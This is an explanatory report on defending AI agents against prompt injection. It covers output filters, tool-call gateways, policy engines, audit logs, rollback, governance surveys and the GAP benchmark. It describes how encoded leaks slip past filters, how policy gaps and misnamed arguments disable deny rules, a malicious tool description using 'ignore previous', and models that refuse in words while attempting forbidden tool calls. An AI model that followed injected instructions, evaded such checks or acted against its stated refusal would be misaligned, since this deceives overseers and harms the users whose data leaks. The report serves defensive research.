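A larger problem is that the filter and the scoring both relied on matching text. If the chatbot had spelled out the token letter by letter or encoded it in base64, the filter would have passed the reply and the scoring would have recorded no leak, so a score of zero was close to guaranteed, whatever the number of attacks. The researchers acknowledge that both would miss encoded and paraphrased leaks. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a text search reliably stops exact copies. Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping secrets out of prompts altogether, which is safer because the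 model then has no token to leak.

A blocked reply can reveal information. If an attacker asks the chatbot to repeat a guessed code and the filter blocks the answer, the attacker learns that the guess was probably right. This is a much bigger problem for a four-digit code than for a long random token, which an attacker is unlikely to guess.

An exact-match check works only when someone can list the forbidden values in advance. The shop knows its own tokens, and the office agent's employer has its customers' phone numbers in a database, so code could search each chat message for them. Other data has a recognizable form even when nobody has listed the values. An example in Guardrails AI's *Use on fail actions* replaces a name and an email address with placeholders. A simple pattern can find most email addresses, though names are harder. Nobody can list every sentence that would reveal an unannounced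 merger. A list of forbidden accounts would not have stopped the refund either, because ACC-204471 is a valid account for another customer's money.

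## The case for a gateway on every tool call

The refund to ACC-204471 does no harm until the payment system executes it. Supporters of tool-call gateways therefore want software to decide whether to allow each call just before it is executed, using written rules that no prompt can change.

As Microsoft pointed out in April, MCP has no built-in point where software decides whether an agent may make a particular tool call. Many developers rely on instructions in the system prompt instead. Microsoft objected in June that those instructions share the model's context with text that an attacker may have written. A gateway checks each call against a rule stored where the attacker's text can't change it.

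A policy engine also lets a security team keep the rules for all its agents in files that it can read and test. Rules in an application's code can be strict, but every team writes its own and has to rewrite them when it changes frameworks.

### One call through a gateway

Suppose the office agent has summarized the supplier's proposal and wants to post the summary to the team's chat channel. A full-featured gateway would handle the call like this:

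1. The agent sends the tool's name and arguments, along with a key that identifies the agent.
2. The gateway checks the key and finds the policy for that agent.
3. The policy engine compares the call with the rules and returns allow, deny or hold for approval.
4. If the decision is allow, the gateway takes the chat service's access token from its own store and attaches it to the request.
5. The chat service posts the message and returns a result.
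6. The gateway checks the result for hidden instructions and exposed credentials before the model reads it.
7. The gateway logs the call and the decision.

Products cover different parts of this sequence. Microsoft's toolkit has long covered the policy check and the inspection of results, but according to its limitations page, it does not track which access tokens an agent holds or revoke them when a task ends. An agent given an email token for one task could still have it during the next. Version 4.0.0, from June, added a way for the toolkit to supply credentials itself, according to the project's version history, *Releases*.

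A policy for the office agent could look like this, in a simplified version of the toolkit's format:

```yaml
default_action: deny
rules:
  - name: small-customer-lookup
    condition: "tool == 'read_customers' and args.limit <= 20"
    action: allow
  - name: post-to-team
    condition: "tool == 'post_message' and args.channel == 'team'"
    action: allow
  - name: post-to-public
    condition: "tool == 'post_message' and args.channel == 'public'"
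    action: require_approval
```

The first line tells the engine to deny any call that no rule covers. Here are three calls the agent might propose:

| Proposed call | Matching rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Post the summary to "team" | post-to-team | Allow |
| Read 5,000 customer records | None | Deny |
| Post customers' phone numbers to "public" | post-to-public | Hold for approval |

Even if the hidden instruction included a claim that the chief executive had approved the lookup, the engine would still deny the lookup, because it checks only the call. But this protection comes from the conditions on the arguments, since a policy that only listed permitted tools would have allowed all three calls.

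The policy would still let the agent look up 20 customers and post their phone numbers to the team channel, because the rule covers where a message goes but not what it contains. Singh and Srinivasa (2026) studied this problem in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, using a coding agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service. The agent ran in a sandbox with no network access, and a mediator outside the sandbox sent the requests that a guard had approved. The guard checked only the destination, so the mediator delivered secrets along with the legitimate reports.

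Singh and Srinivasa then blocked any upload that contained a complete line from a sensitive file. Two attacks in their larger test set got past this by sending a secret value without the label in front of it. In a separate experiment, they required the upload to match an approved text exactly. This stopped both attacks but also rejected both legitimate uploads whose formatting differed slightly. A version that tolerated the formatting differences accepted the legitimate uploads and still stopped the attacks. The two experiments had only 12 and 4 runs on a single model, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

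### When rules conflict

In a larger policy, several rules can match the same call. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification from May, gives each rule a priority. The engine checks rules from highest priority to lowest and applies the first match. If "allow database tools" has priority 50 and "deny deletions" has priority 10, the agent can delete records. A developer can instead choose a mode in which any matching deny rule overrides the allow rules.

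Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, uses a policy language called Cedar. Cedar denies a request unless a "permit" rule matches it, and any matching "forbid" rule overrides every permit, according to the blog Business Tech Navigator. Nobody has to rank the rules, and an empty policy blocks everything. But Cedar enforces only the limits someone wrote, so a permit rule for every chat channel would let a hijacked agent leak data through any of them. The blog goes too far in calling Cedar's rules a mathematical guarantee that a hijacked agent can't exceed its limits.

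Microsoft's toolkit can use Cedar too, but under the draft specification the engine checks Cedar policies only when none of the toolkit's own rules match. An "allow" in the toolkit's format would therefore take effect without the engine checking for a Cedar "forbid".

The draft also lets policies in subfolders add to a company-wide policy. A subfolder's rule cannot replace a company-wide deny, and in Microsoft's example, a development team tries to re-enable deletions and fails. Read literally, however, the draft blocks only a replacement with the same rule name, so a rule with a new name and a higher priority would come first in the combined list and allow the deletion. A subfolder's policy can also switch off inheritance, which removes the company-wide rules. Elsewhere the draft requires a deny from any source to block the action. Because the draft contradicts itself, a company that relies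 on inherited rules should test them.

Policies also need upkeep. According to *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment of the software by the consultancy Rubinlake, changing a rule means editing a file, running tests and deploying the result. Compliance and legal staff therefore depend on engineers to change rules.

### Checking tools before the first call

A gateway can inspect the tools a server offers before the agent proposes any call. In Microsoft's example, the description of a tool named "read_flie" contains an instruction to send the contents of all files to an outside address. The toolkit's scanner gives the tool a risk score of 85 out of 100. Two of its three warnings come from suspicious phrases in the description, and the third from the name's resemblance to "read_file". Microsoft suggests showing the model only tools that score 30 or lower, and adjusting that threshold based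 on how many false alarms a team can accept.

This example uses easily recognized phrases, such as "ignore previous". A description that gave the same instruction in polite business English might score much lower, since the toolkit's pattern-based input detector also misses paraphrases.

A server could also pass the scan and change its tool later. To catch this, the draft specification recommends checking the tool against a registered hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the content does. In strict mode, the gateway blocks any tool without a registered hash, while in the looser mode it should let unknown tools through with a warning. A matching hash shows that the tool is the one someone registered, but whoever registers it still has to judge whether it is safe.

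Hiding a dangerous tool makes the model less likely to call it, but this is only a partial defense because a hidden instruction can supply the tool's name. AI Agent Gateway, open-source software from the security company Tuskira, shortens each agent's tool list and checks permission again when the agent calls a tool (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI Agent Gateway*). If an attacker persuades the agent to call a tool that is not on its list, the gateway refuses the call.

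### Microsoft's red-team test

Microsoft tested the case against prompt instructions with 60 prompts, of which 45 were adversarial and 15 were valid requests. With only safety instructions in the prompt, the agent violated the policy at a rate of 26.67%. Microsoft describes this as more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeding, which fits 12 of the 45. (The percentage would also fit 16 of all 60 prompts, but that reading doesn't match Microsoft's description.)

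The result supports Microsoft's modest conclusion that instructions alone are not a security boundary. It is weaker evidence of how often prompts fail in general, because the rate depends on the model, the wording of the instructions and the difficulty of the attacks, all of which Microsoft chose.

Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, the project's introductory page, reports a violation rate of 0.00% for the toolkit's own enforcement alongside that figure. A rule engine should score zero on this kind of test. If the policy forbids deleting a table and the engine checks each call correctly, no deletion gets through. The zero is useful evidence that the software applies its rules, but it doesn't show whether the rules cover the attacks a company will face. In Microsoft's version of the office example, the agent posts the customer list to a public channel and the violation rate is still zero,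 because the policy permits both calls.

The sample is also small. Even if the 45 attacks were a random selection from all the attacks an agent would meet, a true failure rate $p$ as high as 6.4% would still produce no failures in one test out of 20:

$$(1-p)^{45} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.064$$

By the same calculation, a perfect score on the 15 valid requests would be compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 18%. The attacks were also not a random sample. People who know a system's rules tend to think of attacks that the rules address, so the failure rate on unfamiliar attacks could be much higher than the calculated rate.

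Evidence from outside Microsoft is thin and mostly secondhand. Rubinlake reports that an independent review of the toolkit's code found 15 ways around its enforcement, although the reviewers considered the architecture sound in principle. The release notes for version 4.0.0 list fixes for authorization bypasses, so at least some such bypasses were real. Microsoft has also described the toolkit as doing more than its code did. In April, the company said a four-level privilege system enforced minimal permissions, but the May release notes for version 3.6.0 describe those levels as "previously stubs", meaning placeholder code. Rubinlake found no documented production deployments and recommended a limited trial on one non-critical agent.

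### Progent and AgentSpec

Fixed policies must allow everything an agent might legitimately do, so they usually permit more than any one task requires. *Progent* (2025) describes a system that can narrow them for each request. Its rules permit or forbid tools and restrict their arguments, using the JSON Schema notation from the refund example. A rule can also specify what the agent should do instead when the system blocks a call.

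A person can write the rules, or a language model can draft them from the user's request. If an employee asks the office agent to summarize a proposal and tell the team, the model could permit the agent to read the file and post to one channel. The task doesn't require the customer database, so a good draft would forbid the lookup that starts the attack. The check on each call is still deterministic when a model drafts the rules.

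Some tasks need permissions that nobody could predict from the request. For example, an email might ask the agent to read a second document. Progent therefore has a model decide after a tool call whether the result requires a change to the rules and, if so, rewrite them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the result may contain an attacker's instructions, which could lead the model to loosen the rules.

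A solver can limit this danger. It is a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. For a proposed change from an old policy to a new one, it can in effect look for a call $c$ such that

$$\text{new policy allows } c \;\wedge\; \text{old policy forbids } c.$$

If the new policy allows no call that the old one blocked, the change only removes permissions. Lowering the office agent's lookup limit from 20 records to 10 would pass this test. Raising it to 50 would fail, because the new policy would allow a lookup of 21 records. The current version of Progent, as Singh and Srinivasa describe it, can reduce permissions automatically but needs approval to expand them.

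They also give the results from Progent's revised evaluation on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o:

| Measure | Without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 79.4% | 76.3% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 54.0% | 61.3% |

The agent completed more of its tasks under attack with Progent than without it, presumably because fewer attacks diverted it. These are the developers' own figures for one model, in a setting labeled "Auto-Approve", which suggests that nobody reviewed the changes that added permissions. If so, the 1.0% does not measure how much protection human review would add. Progent checks only tool calls, so it does not stop an attack that just changes the agent's written answer.

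*AgentSpec* (2025) builds each rule from a triggering event, a condition and a response. For the shop's support agent, the trigger could be a proposed refund, the condition an amount above 200 euros, and the response a request for the user's confirmation. AgentSpec can also stop the action, replace it with another, or make the agent reexamine what it is doing. Reexamination depends on the model again, so it loses some of the predictability that makes written rules attractive.

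AgentSpec has implementations for agents that execute code, for robots and for autonomous driving. The format suits these settings because stopping is not always the right response. Blocking a database deletion leaves the data unchanged, but a moving car keeps moving if the system only blocks its next action.

### Inside the agent's process or outside it

Microsoft's *Ship agents to production without losing sleep* shows how a developer can add the company's toolkit to a tool with two lines of Python. The code puts a wrapper around the tool that checks the policy each time the agent's software calls the tool. The wrapper runs in the same process as the agent, so the two share memory.

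PolicyLayer, which sells a separate proxy, argues in its blog post *Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit* that a wrapper inside the agent's application is the wrong place for the check. A company usually can't add wrappers inside someone else's application, such as Claude Desktop or Cursor, but it can route the application's MCP traffic through a proxy. PolicyLayer also claims that Microsoft's toolkit can't detect MCP traffic at all. That conflicts with Microsoft's April description of a gateway between MCP clients and servers. Since May, Microsoft has also offered a container that runs the toolkit beside the agent.

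PolicyLayer's argument is stronger for spending limits. Its sample policy caps each charge at $500 and the daily total at $10,000. If that total is stored only in the agent's memory, restarting the agent resets it to zero, whereas a separate proxy can keep counting. A developer could get the same result without a proxy by having the agent's process store the total in a database.

Microsoft's draft specification warns that if the agent and the policy engine run in the same process, a compromised agent could tamper with the check by altering the information the engine receives. For high-security deployments, the draft recommends evaluating policy in a separate process or signing that information.

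How much this matters depends on the agent's tools. The office agent can look up customers and post messages, and neither tool lets the model change the wrapper's code. A coding agent that runs Python in the same process as the wrapper could replace the wrapped tool with the original, so it needs a check outside its reach.

Even a separate policy engine needs other software to carry out its decisions. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* describes the policy layer planned for version 5.0 of the toolkit. That layer can evaluate an agent's activity at eight points, from startup to shutdown, and return a decision to the application. The application must block the call itself, so if a developer requests a decision but forgets to act on it, the tool runs anyway.

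A proxy also depends on how the agent is connected. If the office agent has its own chat token and open network access, it can post a message without going through the proxy. This is the main security argument for a gateway that holds the credentials, like Tuskira's. Pogorelec describes teams that copy access keys into the configuration of every agent on every laptop, where anyone who gets a file also gets the keys. With Tuskira's gateway, the agent has only a key to the gateway, which adds the real credential to a call after approving it, so an agent that bypasses the gateway has no valid login for the service.

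Holding the credentials also makes the gateway a more valuable target and its configuration more important. In Tuskira's gateway, a profile lists the tools an agent may use. If an administrator creates a key without tying it to a profile, whoever holds the key can choose any profile. Someone who stole such a key from an automated build system could then get access to everything the gateway offers. If the key were tied to Tuskira's sample profile for build systems, the thief could call only one tool.

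### What happens when no rule applies

The office agent's policy starts with `default_action: deny`, but Microsoft's toolkit does not require that line. Under the May draft, these situations have the following outcomes:

| Situation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Nobody has loaded a policy | Allow |
| No rule matches and the policy sets no default | Allow |
| The list of permitted tools is empty | Permit every tool |
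| A rule refers to information missing from the call | Treat the rule as not matching |
| The policy engine hits an unexpected error | Deny |

On its limitations page, Microsoft acknowledges the risk in the first row. A developer can install the toolkit, forget to load the policy files and see a dashboard that labels the agent "governed" while every call goes through. The toolkit denies calls if an error occurs during evaluation, so a broken policy engine is safer than one with no rules loaded.

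Missing information can have a similar effect. Suppose a policy allows everything except posts where `channel` is "public", and the chat service renames that argument `channel_id`. The deny rule no longer matches, and the agent can post anywhere. With the office agent's policy, the same change would block every post, so employees would notice and someone would fix the rule.

The draft is inconsistent about what the toolkit should do when an outside policy engine, such as Cedar, fails. In one passage, the toolkit skips an engine that returns an error and eventually uses the default, which may be to allow the call. In another, it must deny the call if it can't communicate with the engine. A team that uses an outside engine should switch it off in a test to see what its version of the toolkit does.

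Later versions do not appear to have changed the rule for missing policies. Microsoft's release notes up to version 4.1.0, from 9 June, list no such change. The overview of the policy layer for version 5.0 requires a denial after runtime errors but does not specify what happens when no policy exists.

Microsoft's own examples also differ, with the sample policy on the toolkit's home page allowing calls by default and the one in its .NET guide denying them. In the documentation for the Strands Agents framework, *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes an integration that denies a call when no rule matches. By default, the integration raises an exception when an error occurs, but a developer can set it to proceed instead.

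Allowing calls by default makes the toolkit easier to try, because an existing agent keeps working while its developer writes the first rules. For production, Microsoft recommends a strict mode that denies anything not explicitly permitted. The toolkit's `agt audit` command reports which policies are loaded and whether the defaults are permissive. A more direct test is to have the deployed agent attempt a harmless call that the policy forbids and confirm that the gateway blocks it.

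## The case for governing an agent over its whole life

A tool-call gateway enforces only the policy it is given, and only on agents whose traffic passes through it. A call it blocks today may succeed next month if someone edits the policy file or gives the agent another route to the tool. Supporters of lifecycle governance therefore want controls that start before an agent's first call and continue after its last. They want a company to know which agents it has, test them, monitor their results and remove their access when they are no longer needed.

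Microsoft built its toolkit partly on this view. It borrowed privilege levels from operating systems, and it took error limits and automatic cut-offs from site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running.

### Knowing which agents exist

An inventory lists each agent with its purpose, its tools and the person responsible for it. Suppose a sales team builds its own agent and gives it a copied database password. The agent's calls never reach the company's gateway, so no runtime rule applies to them. If the agent starts deleting records, the security team may not know who is responsible for it.

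Unregistered projects seem to be common. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports a February poll in which 500 US technology leaders said that 52% of department-level AI initiatives ran without formal approval or oversight. That figure covers all AI projects, and executives can only guess at projects that nobody told them about. In a survey specifically about agents, 47% of 202 technology and security leaders lacked a reliable inventory, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) ran that survey for Cequence, a security vendor.

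Each agent also needs its own identity. If two agents share a service account, you can't tell from the log which one deleted a record, and revoking the account stops both. Microsoft's toolkit gives each agent a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent signs messages with the private key, and other software uses the public key to check who sent them. Policies still have to use the right identifiers. In the toolkit's Python and .NET versions, identifiers began with `did:mesh`, while the TypeScript, Rust and Go versions used `did:agentmesh`. A rule written for one prefix didn't apply to agents with the other. Microsoft planned to fix this mismatch in version 4.0.

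The toolkit also gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1,000 and adjusts its privileges as the score changes. This can help when an agent's behavior deteriorates over several days. It offers less protection against prompt injection, because the office agent may have a perfect record when it opens the supplier's proposal.

Credentials need limits too, because an attacker who hijacks an agent can use any tokens left over from earlier tasks. Microsoft recommends short-lived credentials from a separate secret manager. SafeHarness, the four-layer design by Lin and colleagues, issues a token for each tool at the start of a session, and each token expires by default after 600 seconds or 50 calls. A second task that starts in the same session before the tokens expire still inherits the first task's access.

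### Testing the agent and its policy

A refund agent that sends one refund in 50 to the wrong customer may still make only calls that its policy permits. Testing before release can reveal the fault, but it takes many runs. The chance that $n$ independent test refunds all go to the right customer is $0.98^n$, so a team that ran 20 tests would miss the fault about two times in three. It would need 149 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

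The policy file can contain the fault instead. *Shift-Left Governance for AI Agents*, a post on Microsoft's open-source blog by mosiddi (2026), gives the example of a typing error that silently disables every deny rule. The agent then runs unprotected until someone notices. The post describes checks at four points between a developer's edit and the finished release:

| Point | Example of a check | Failure it can catch |
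|---|---|---|
| Commit, when a developer records a change | Compare the policy with its schema | A rule with a missing field |
| Pull request, when the developer proposes the change to colleagues | Look up known flaws in added software | An update that brings in a vulnerable library |
| Build | Compare internal package names with public ones | An attacker's package with the same name as an internal one |
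| Release | List every component and sign the result | A release that nobody can trace when a component proves vulnerable |

Several checks run more than once, because developers can bypass the ones on their own machines, for instance by editing a file on GitHub's website.

A schema check may still miss a typing error. Suppose a policy allows everything except posts to the public channel, and a developer misspells "channel" in the deny rule:

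```yaml
condition: "args.chanel == 'public'"
```

The rule is structurally correct, with all its fields and a valid operator. But no call has an argument named `chanel`, so the rule never matches and the agent can post anywhere. The same thing happened when the chat service renamed its argument. A test with a sample call would expose the error. The toolkit can evaluate a policy file against a sample call and return the decision and the rule that produced it, so a team could save a few calls with their expected decisions and run them after every edit.

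The automatic checks also find policies by looking for "polic" or "policy" in file names, so they could miss a policy saved as `office-rules.yaml`. The sample build files in mosiddi's post break one of the post's own rules. The toolkit flags build steps that load software from a branch, whose contents can change, but the samples load Microsoft's checks from the branch `main`.

### Error limits in production

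Tests can't cover everything customers will ask, so a team can release a new version to 5% of customers first. If a shop handles 10,000 refunds a day and the new version gets 4% wrong, a full release would cause 400 errors on the first day, and a gateway might approve them all. A staged rollout would limit that version's first-day errors to about 20.

After release, the team needs a measure for deciding when to intervene. Microsoft's toolkit uses service level objectives, which are targets such as "99% of this month's refunds go to the right account". With 100,000 refunds a month, that target allows 1,000 misdirected refunds, which is called the error budget. If the agent misdirects 600 in the first week, the team can stop releasing changes or narrow the agent's permissions before the agent misses the target.

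A log of attempted actions is a poor basis for counting errors, however. Microsoft gives the example of a web service that returns its normal success code with out-of-date data. The toolkit's log then shows that the action was allowed and executed, although the agent didn't get what it needed. With a live market-data feed, the toolkit checks the agent's decision to subscribe but none of the messages that follow. Unless someone checks the results of actions, the error budget counts only failures that somebody notices. Microsoft was working on a way for developers to check each result and record it as succeeded, failed or unknown.

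A monthly budget also reacts too slowly when an agent goes wrong within minutes. Suppose the chat service posts each message but times out before confirming it, so the agent keeps trying. Every attempt is a permitted call, and the team receives the same message 200 times. A circuit breaker counts recent failures and blocks further calls once they pass a limit. After a pause, it typically lets a call through to test whether the service has recovered.

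SafeHarness has a similar mechanism that adds scrutiny instead of cutting the agent off. It tracks the last 20 actions, and if more than 30% of them triggered a violation, it sends every later call to a model judge, including calls that its rules alone would have approved.

Microsoft's toolkit also has a kill switch for stopping an agent in an emergency. Stopping the agent's main process may leave scheduled jobs and background processes running, and Toyoda and colleagues list both among the ways an agent can act without a new tool call. An effective shutdown ends those too and revokes the agent's credentials.

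### A log that reveals tampering

After a shutdown, investigators need a record they can trust. Ge found that OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, kept its logs in an ordinary directory, where a compromised agent could overwrite or delete them. Ge's design records each call's arguments, return value, time and agent identity in a store that accepts additions but not edits.

A hash chain makes edits detectable. A cryptographic hash function $H$ turns any data into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find two different inputs with the same one. If $e_i$ is the $i$-th log entry, the log stores it with the fingerprint

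$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i),$$

where $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. Each fingerprint thus depends on every entry so far. Suppose someone edits the second entry in the office agent's log, changing "read 20 customer records" to "read 2". With invented, shortened fingerprints, the result might be:

| Entry | Fingerprint in the log | Fingerprint recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the supplier's proposal | 7c1e | 7c1e |
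| 2. Read 20 customer records (edited to 2) | b940 | 31da |
| 3. Posted a message to the team | 05f7 | e26b |

An auditor who recomputes the chain sees the mismatch at entry 2. The attacker can replace b940 with 31da, but then entry 3 no longer matches, so the attacker has to replace every later fingerprint too. Someone with write access to the whole file can do that and leave a consistent chain.

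To catch this, the company must keep a copy of the latest fingerprint where the attacker can't change it. If the copy is 05f7 and the rewritten chain ends in e26b, someone has altered the log. The copy also reveals if an attacker has deleted the last few entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. If the company saves a copy once an hour, though, an attacker can still rewrite entries made since the last copy.

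A valid chain doesn't prove that the log is complete or accurate. If the office agent bypasses the gateway and posts a message with its own chat token, the log has no entry for that message, but the chain is still valid. An entry that was false when the software wrote it also gets a valid fingerprint. To find missing actions, the company has to compare the log with another record, such as the chat service's own message history.

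### Checkpoints and rollback in SafeHarness

Rollback tries to undo the damage. SafeHarness saves a checkpoint every three steps, containing the agent's files, its stored memory and the length of its execution history. When a check concludes that an attacker caused a proposed call, the system blocks the call, restores the latest checkpoint and reduces the agent's privileges by one level:

| Level | Tools the agent loses |
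|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Destructive tools |
| 2 | Network tools as well |
| 3 | Tools that execute code as well |
| 4 | Everything except reading |

The agent regains one level after five safe actions in a row, so a single false alarm doesn't restrict it permanently. But a hidden instruction that stays in its context could lead it to make five harmless calls to regain a level before making a harmful one.

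A rollback can happen only after two checks fail to settle whether to allow a call. First, rules give each call a risk score between 0 and 1. By default, they approve calls that score below 0.3 and block those that score 0.7 or more. A model judges the rest, and if its verdict is uncertain, a second prompt is used to determine whether the user or an attacker caused the call. Only the answer "attacker" triggers a rollback. A command to drop a whole database scores 0.95, so the rules block it but don't undo any changes the attacker made to files in earlier steps.

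The latest checkpoint may also be contaminated. If a poisoned document alters the agent's memory at step 2 and the system saves a checkpoint at step 3, a rollback at step 5 can restore the altered memory. Rolling back also cannot take back a chat message that colleagues have already read.

Lin and colleagues tested the whole system on 200 tasks with simulated tools, five kinds of attack and three agent designs. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in its non-reasoning mode, the results were:

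| Measure | Single agent | Agent with a critic | Agent with learned skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no protection | 49.2% | 39.4% | 60.9% |
| Attack success, safety prompt only | 38.7% | 29.2% | 53.0% |
| Attack success, SafeHarness | 26.4% | 20.2% | 38.0% |
| Meaningful responses, no protection | 95.3% | 86.5% | 95.3% |
| Meaningful responses, SafeHarness | 94.3% | 77.9% | 95.1% |

SafeHarness cut attack success by 19 to 23 percentage points, but at least a fifth of the attacks still succeeded. A safety prompt alone achieved 34% to 53% of that reduction, depending on the agent design. For reasoning mode, the paper's text reports reductions of 23.9 to 24.7 points across all three designs, but its table shows 16.5 points for the agent with a critic.

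These figures cover all four layers together, so rollback's contribution can't be separated out. Rollback probably contributed little against one of the hardest attacks, in which the researchers inserted a false conversation that authorized the agent to do anything. The false conversation was in place before the first step, so there was no earlier checkpoint to restore. For the agent with learned skills, that attack's success rate fell only from 70% to 54%.

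In these tests, GPT-4o-mini also both judged proposed calls during each run and graded the outcome afterwards, so an attack it missed during the run could go undetected in grading too.

### Retiring an agent

A gateway will accept calls from an abandoned agent as long as the agent's key works and policy permits the calls. In EMA's survey, about 30% of agent pilots had stopped indefinitely or for good, and many of them still had credentials and access to live systems. EMA recommends treating retirement as a security task, which means revoking the agent's credentials and removing its permissions. The team should also cancel the agent's scheduled jobs and keep its logs. The team can't do this for agents it doesn't know about, so retirement depends on the inventory.

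### Legal duties and voluntary guidance

The EU AI Act turns some of these practices into legal duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. Such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and the companies that provide and use it must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. People must be able to oversee and interrupt the system. An agent that summarizes suppliers' proposals would normally fall outside these rules.

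The duties do not apply yet. Microsoft's April announcement gave August 2026 as the starting date, but an amending law has since postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The AI risk management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 is voluntary and covers AI in general. It calls for documented responsibilities, continuing review and executive accountability, according to Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*. It also covers third-party systems and contingency plans for serious failures. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is also voluntary but addresses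 agents directly. It recommends limiting an agent's autonomy and access before deployment, keeping people accountable for it, and monitoring it as it goes into use.

### When governance is only paperwork

A company can have a policy, an owner and a completed risk assessment for every agent without restricting what any of them can do. The same objection applies to one check that mosiddi describes, which blocks a code change until its author completes a checklist of reviews, including security, privacy and legal. The software can count ticked boxes and require a minimum amount of text, but it can't verify that anyone carried out the security review.

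Surveys suggest a wide gap between documents and controls. In EMA's survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, yet only 32.7% gave agents the minimum access, and only 34.2% checked an agent's authorization when it acted. Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026) reports similar findings from OneTrust, which sells governance software. Risk classification and impact assessments were the most common governance activities, while only 5% of respondents said that coordination and accountability were defined across the AI lifecycle.

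EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports on a larger survey, which asked about working controls. In July and August, 1,754 senior business and government leaders in 25 countries responded, all from organizations that use agents. About 65% said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access, and 52% monitored most or all of their agents in real time. Only 6% reported monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents.

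Among organizations that reported an incorrect action by an agent, 77% of those in that 6% had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the others. This is modest evidence that the controls work. The 6% is only about 105 organizations, the data is self-reported, and a company that is good at monitoring may be better run in other ways. EY, which sells consulting on the subject, says the findings show correlation rather than causation.

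A drill gives a company better evidence about its own controls. Staff can pick an agent from the inventory, have it attempt something harmless outside its permitted scope, and time how long the company takes to notice and cut off the agent's access. In EMA's survey, 32.2% said they could detect and contain such an action automatically within minutes, while 54.5% said they needed hours and manual work.

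## Does safe text mean safe action?

Most safety testing only checks whether a model refuses harmful requests in writing, which takes less staff time than running a drill to see what an agent does. These tests are a good guide to how agents behave, and checks on text cover much of the risk, if a model that refuses in writing also doesn't use its tools to carry out the request. But if a model can refuse and act anyway, its actions need a separate check.

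Safety training mostly rewards good written answers, so it may change what a model writes more than which tools it calls. This is a plausible reason why a model might write safe text but still take unsafe actions. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) offer it as a hypothesis to explain their results in *Mind the GAP*.

### The GAP benchmark

In February, Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and IT infrastructure. In each field, seven scenarios contained requests for restricted data or actions, some with added pressure such as a false emergency. Two more contained requests for permitted data, to measure false alarms.

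The researchers ran each scenario with three system prompts. The neutral prompt described the agent's role and tools, the safety-reinforced prompt also told the agent to verify authorization before any call, and the tool-encouraging prompt urged it to call tools proactively. The researchers also varied the wording of the request and whether software ignored, logged or blocked forbidden calls. They repeated each combination three times, which gave them 17,420 usable runs.

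A run is tool-call-safe if the model attempts no forbidden call. It is text-safe if the model's final reply contains a refusal and none of the personal data planted in the tools. A GAP case is text-safe but not tool-call-safe, meaning the model refused in words and attempted the action anyway. These are the results for the restricted requests:

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral prompt | No forbidden call, safety prompt | No forbidden call, tool-encouraging prompt | GAP cases, safety prompt | GAP cases, tool-encouraging prompt |
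|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 7% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 5% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 7% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 6% | 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 4% | 8% |

The safety prompt made every model safer, but 219 GAP cases remained, about 5% of those runs. Nearly half were in the legal scenarios.

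The rate is much higher as a share of refusals. With the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those runs, or 79%. Claude's rate with the same prompt was 7%. In some runs, GPT-5.2 masked personal data in its reply but put the real values in a tool call's arguments, where a filter that read only the reply would have missed them.

Blocking forbidden calls with Edictum, Cartagena's own open-source library, reduced leaks. The benchmark defines a leak as a forbidden call followed by personal data in the reply. With the neutral prompt, the leak rate fell by 6 percentage points for Claude and 31 for GLM, with the other models in between. The share of runs in which a model attempted a forbidden call did not change detectably.

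Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that enforcement catches bad calls but does not deter models from attempting them. Their design could hardly have shown deterrence, though, because models were given no information about the rules until the software denied a call, and by then the benchmark had already counted the attempt. A fairer test would give models the rules in advance or count further attempts after the first denial.

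### What a GAP case may contain

An attempt in this benchmark would not necessarily cause harm in a real system. The simulated tools had no login or server-side permissions and returned all their data regardless of the request. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that held sensitive data counted as forbidden, even if a real database would have returned only the records the user was allowed to see.

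The scoring also rewards models that avoid tools. Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs with the neutral prompt. Among runs with at least one call, its tool-call-safe rate was 24%, compared with 11% to 15% for the other models. Those rates are low partly because the benchmark forbade most of the useful tools.

The benchmark scores only the final reply, after all the tool calls have ended. An agent that opens a restricted record, recognizes the problem and declines to share it therefore counts as a GAP case. So does an agent that attempts a call that is blocked and then writes that it cannot help.

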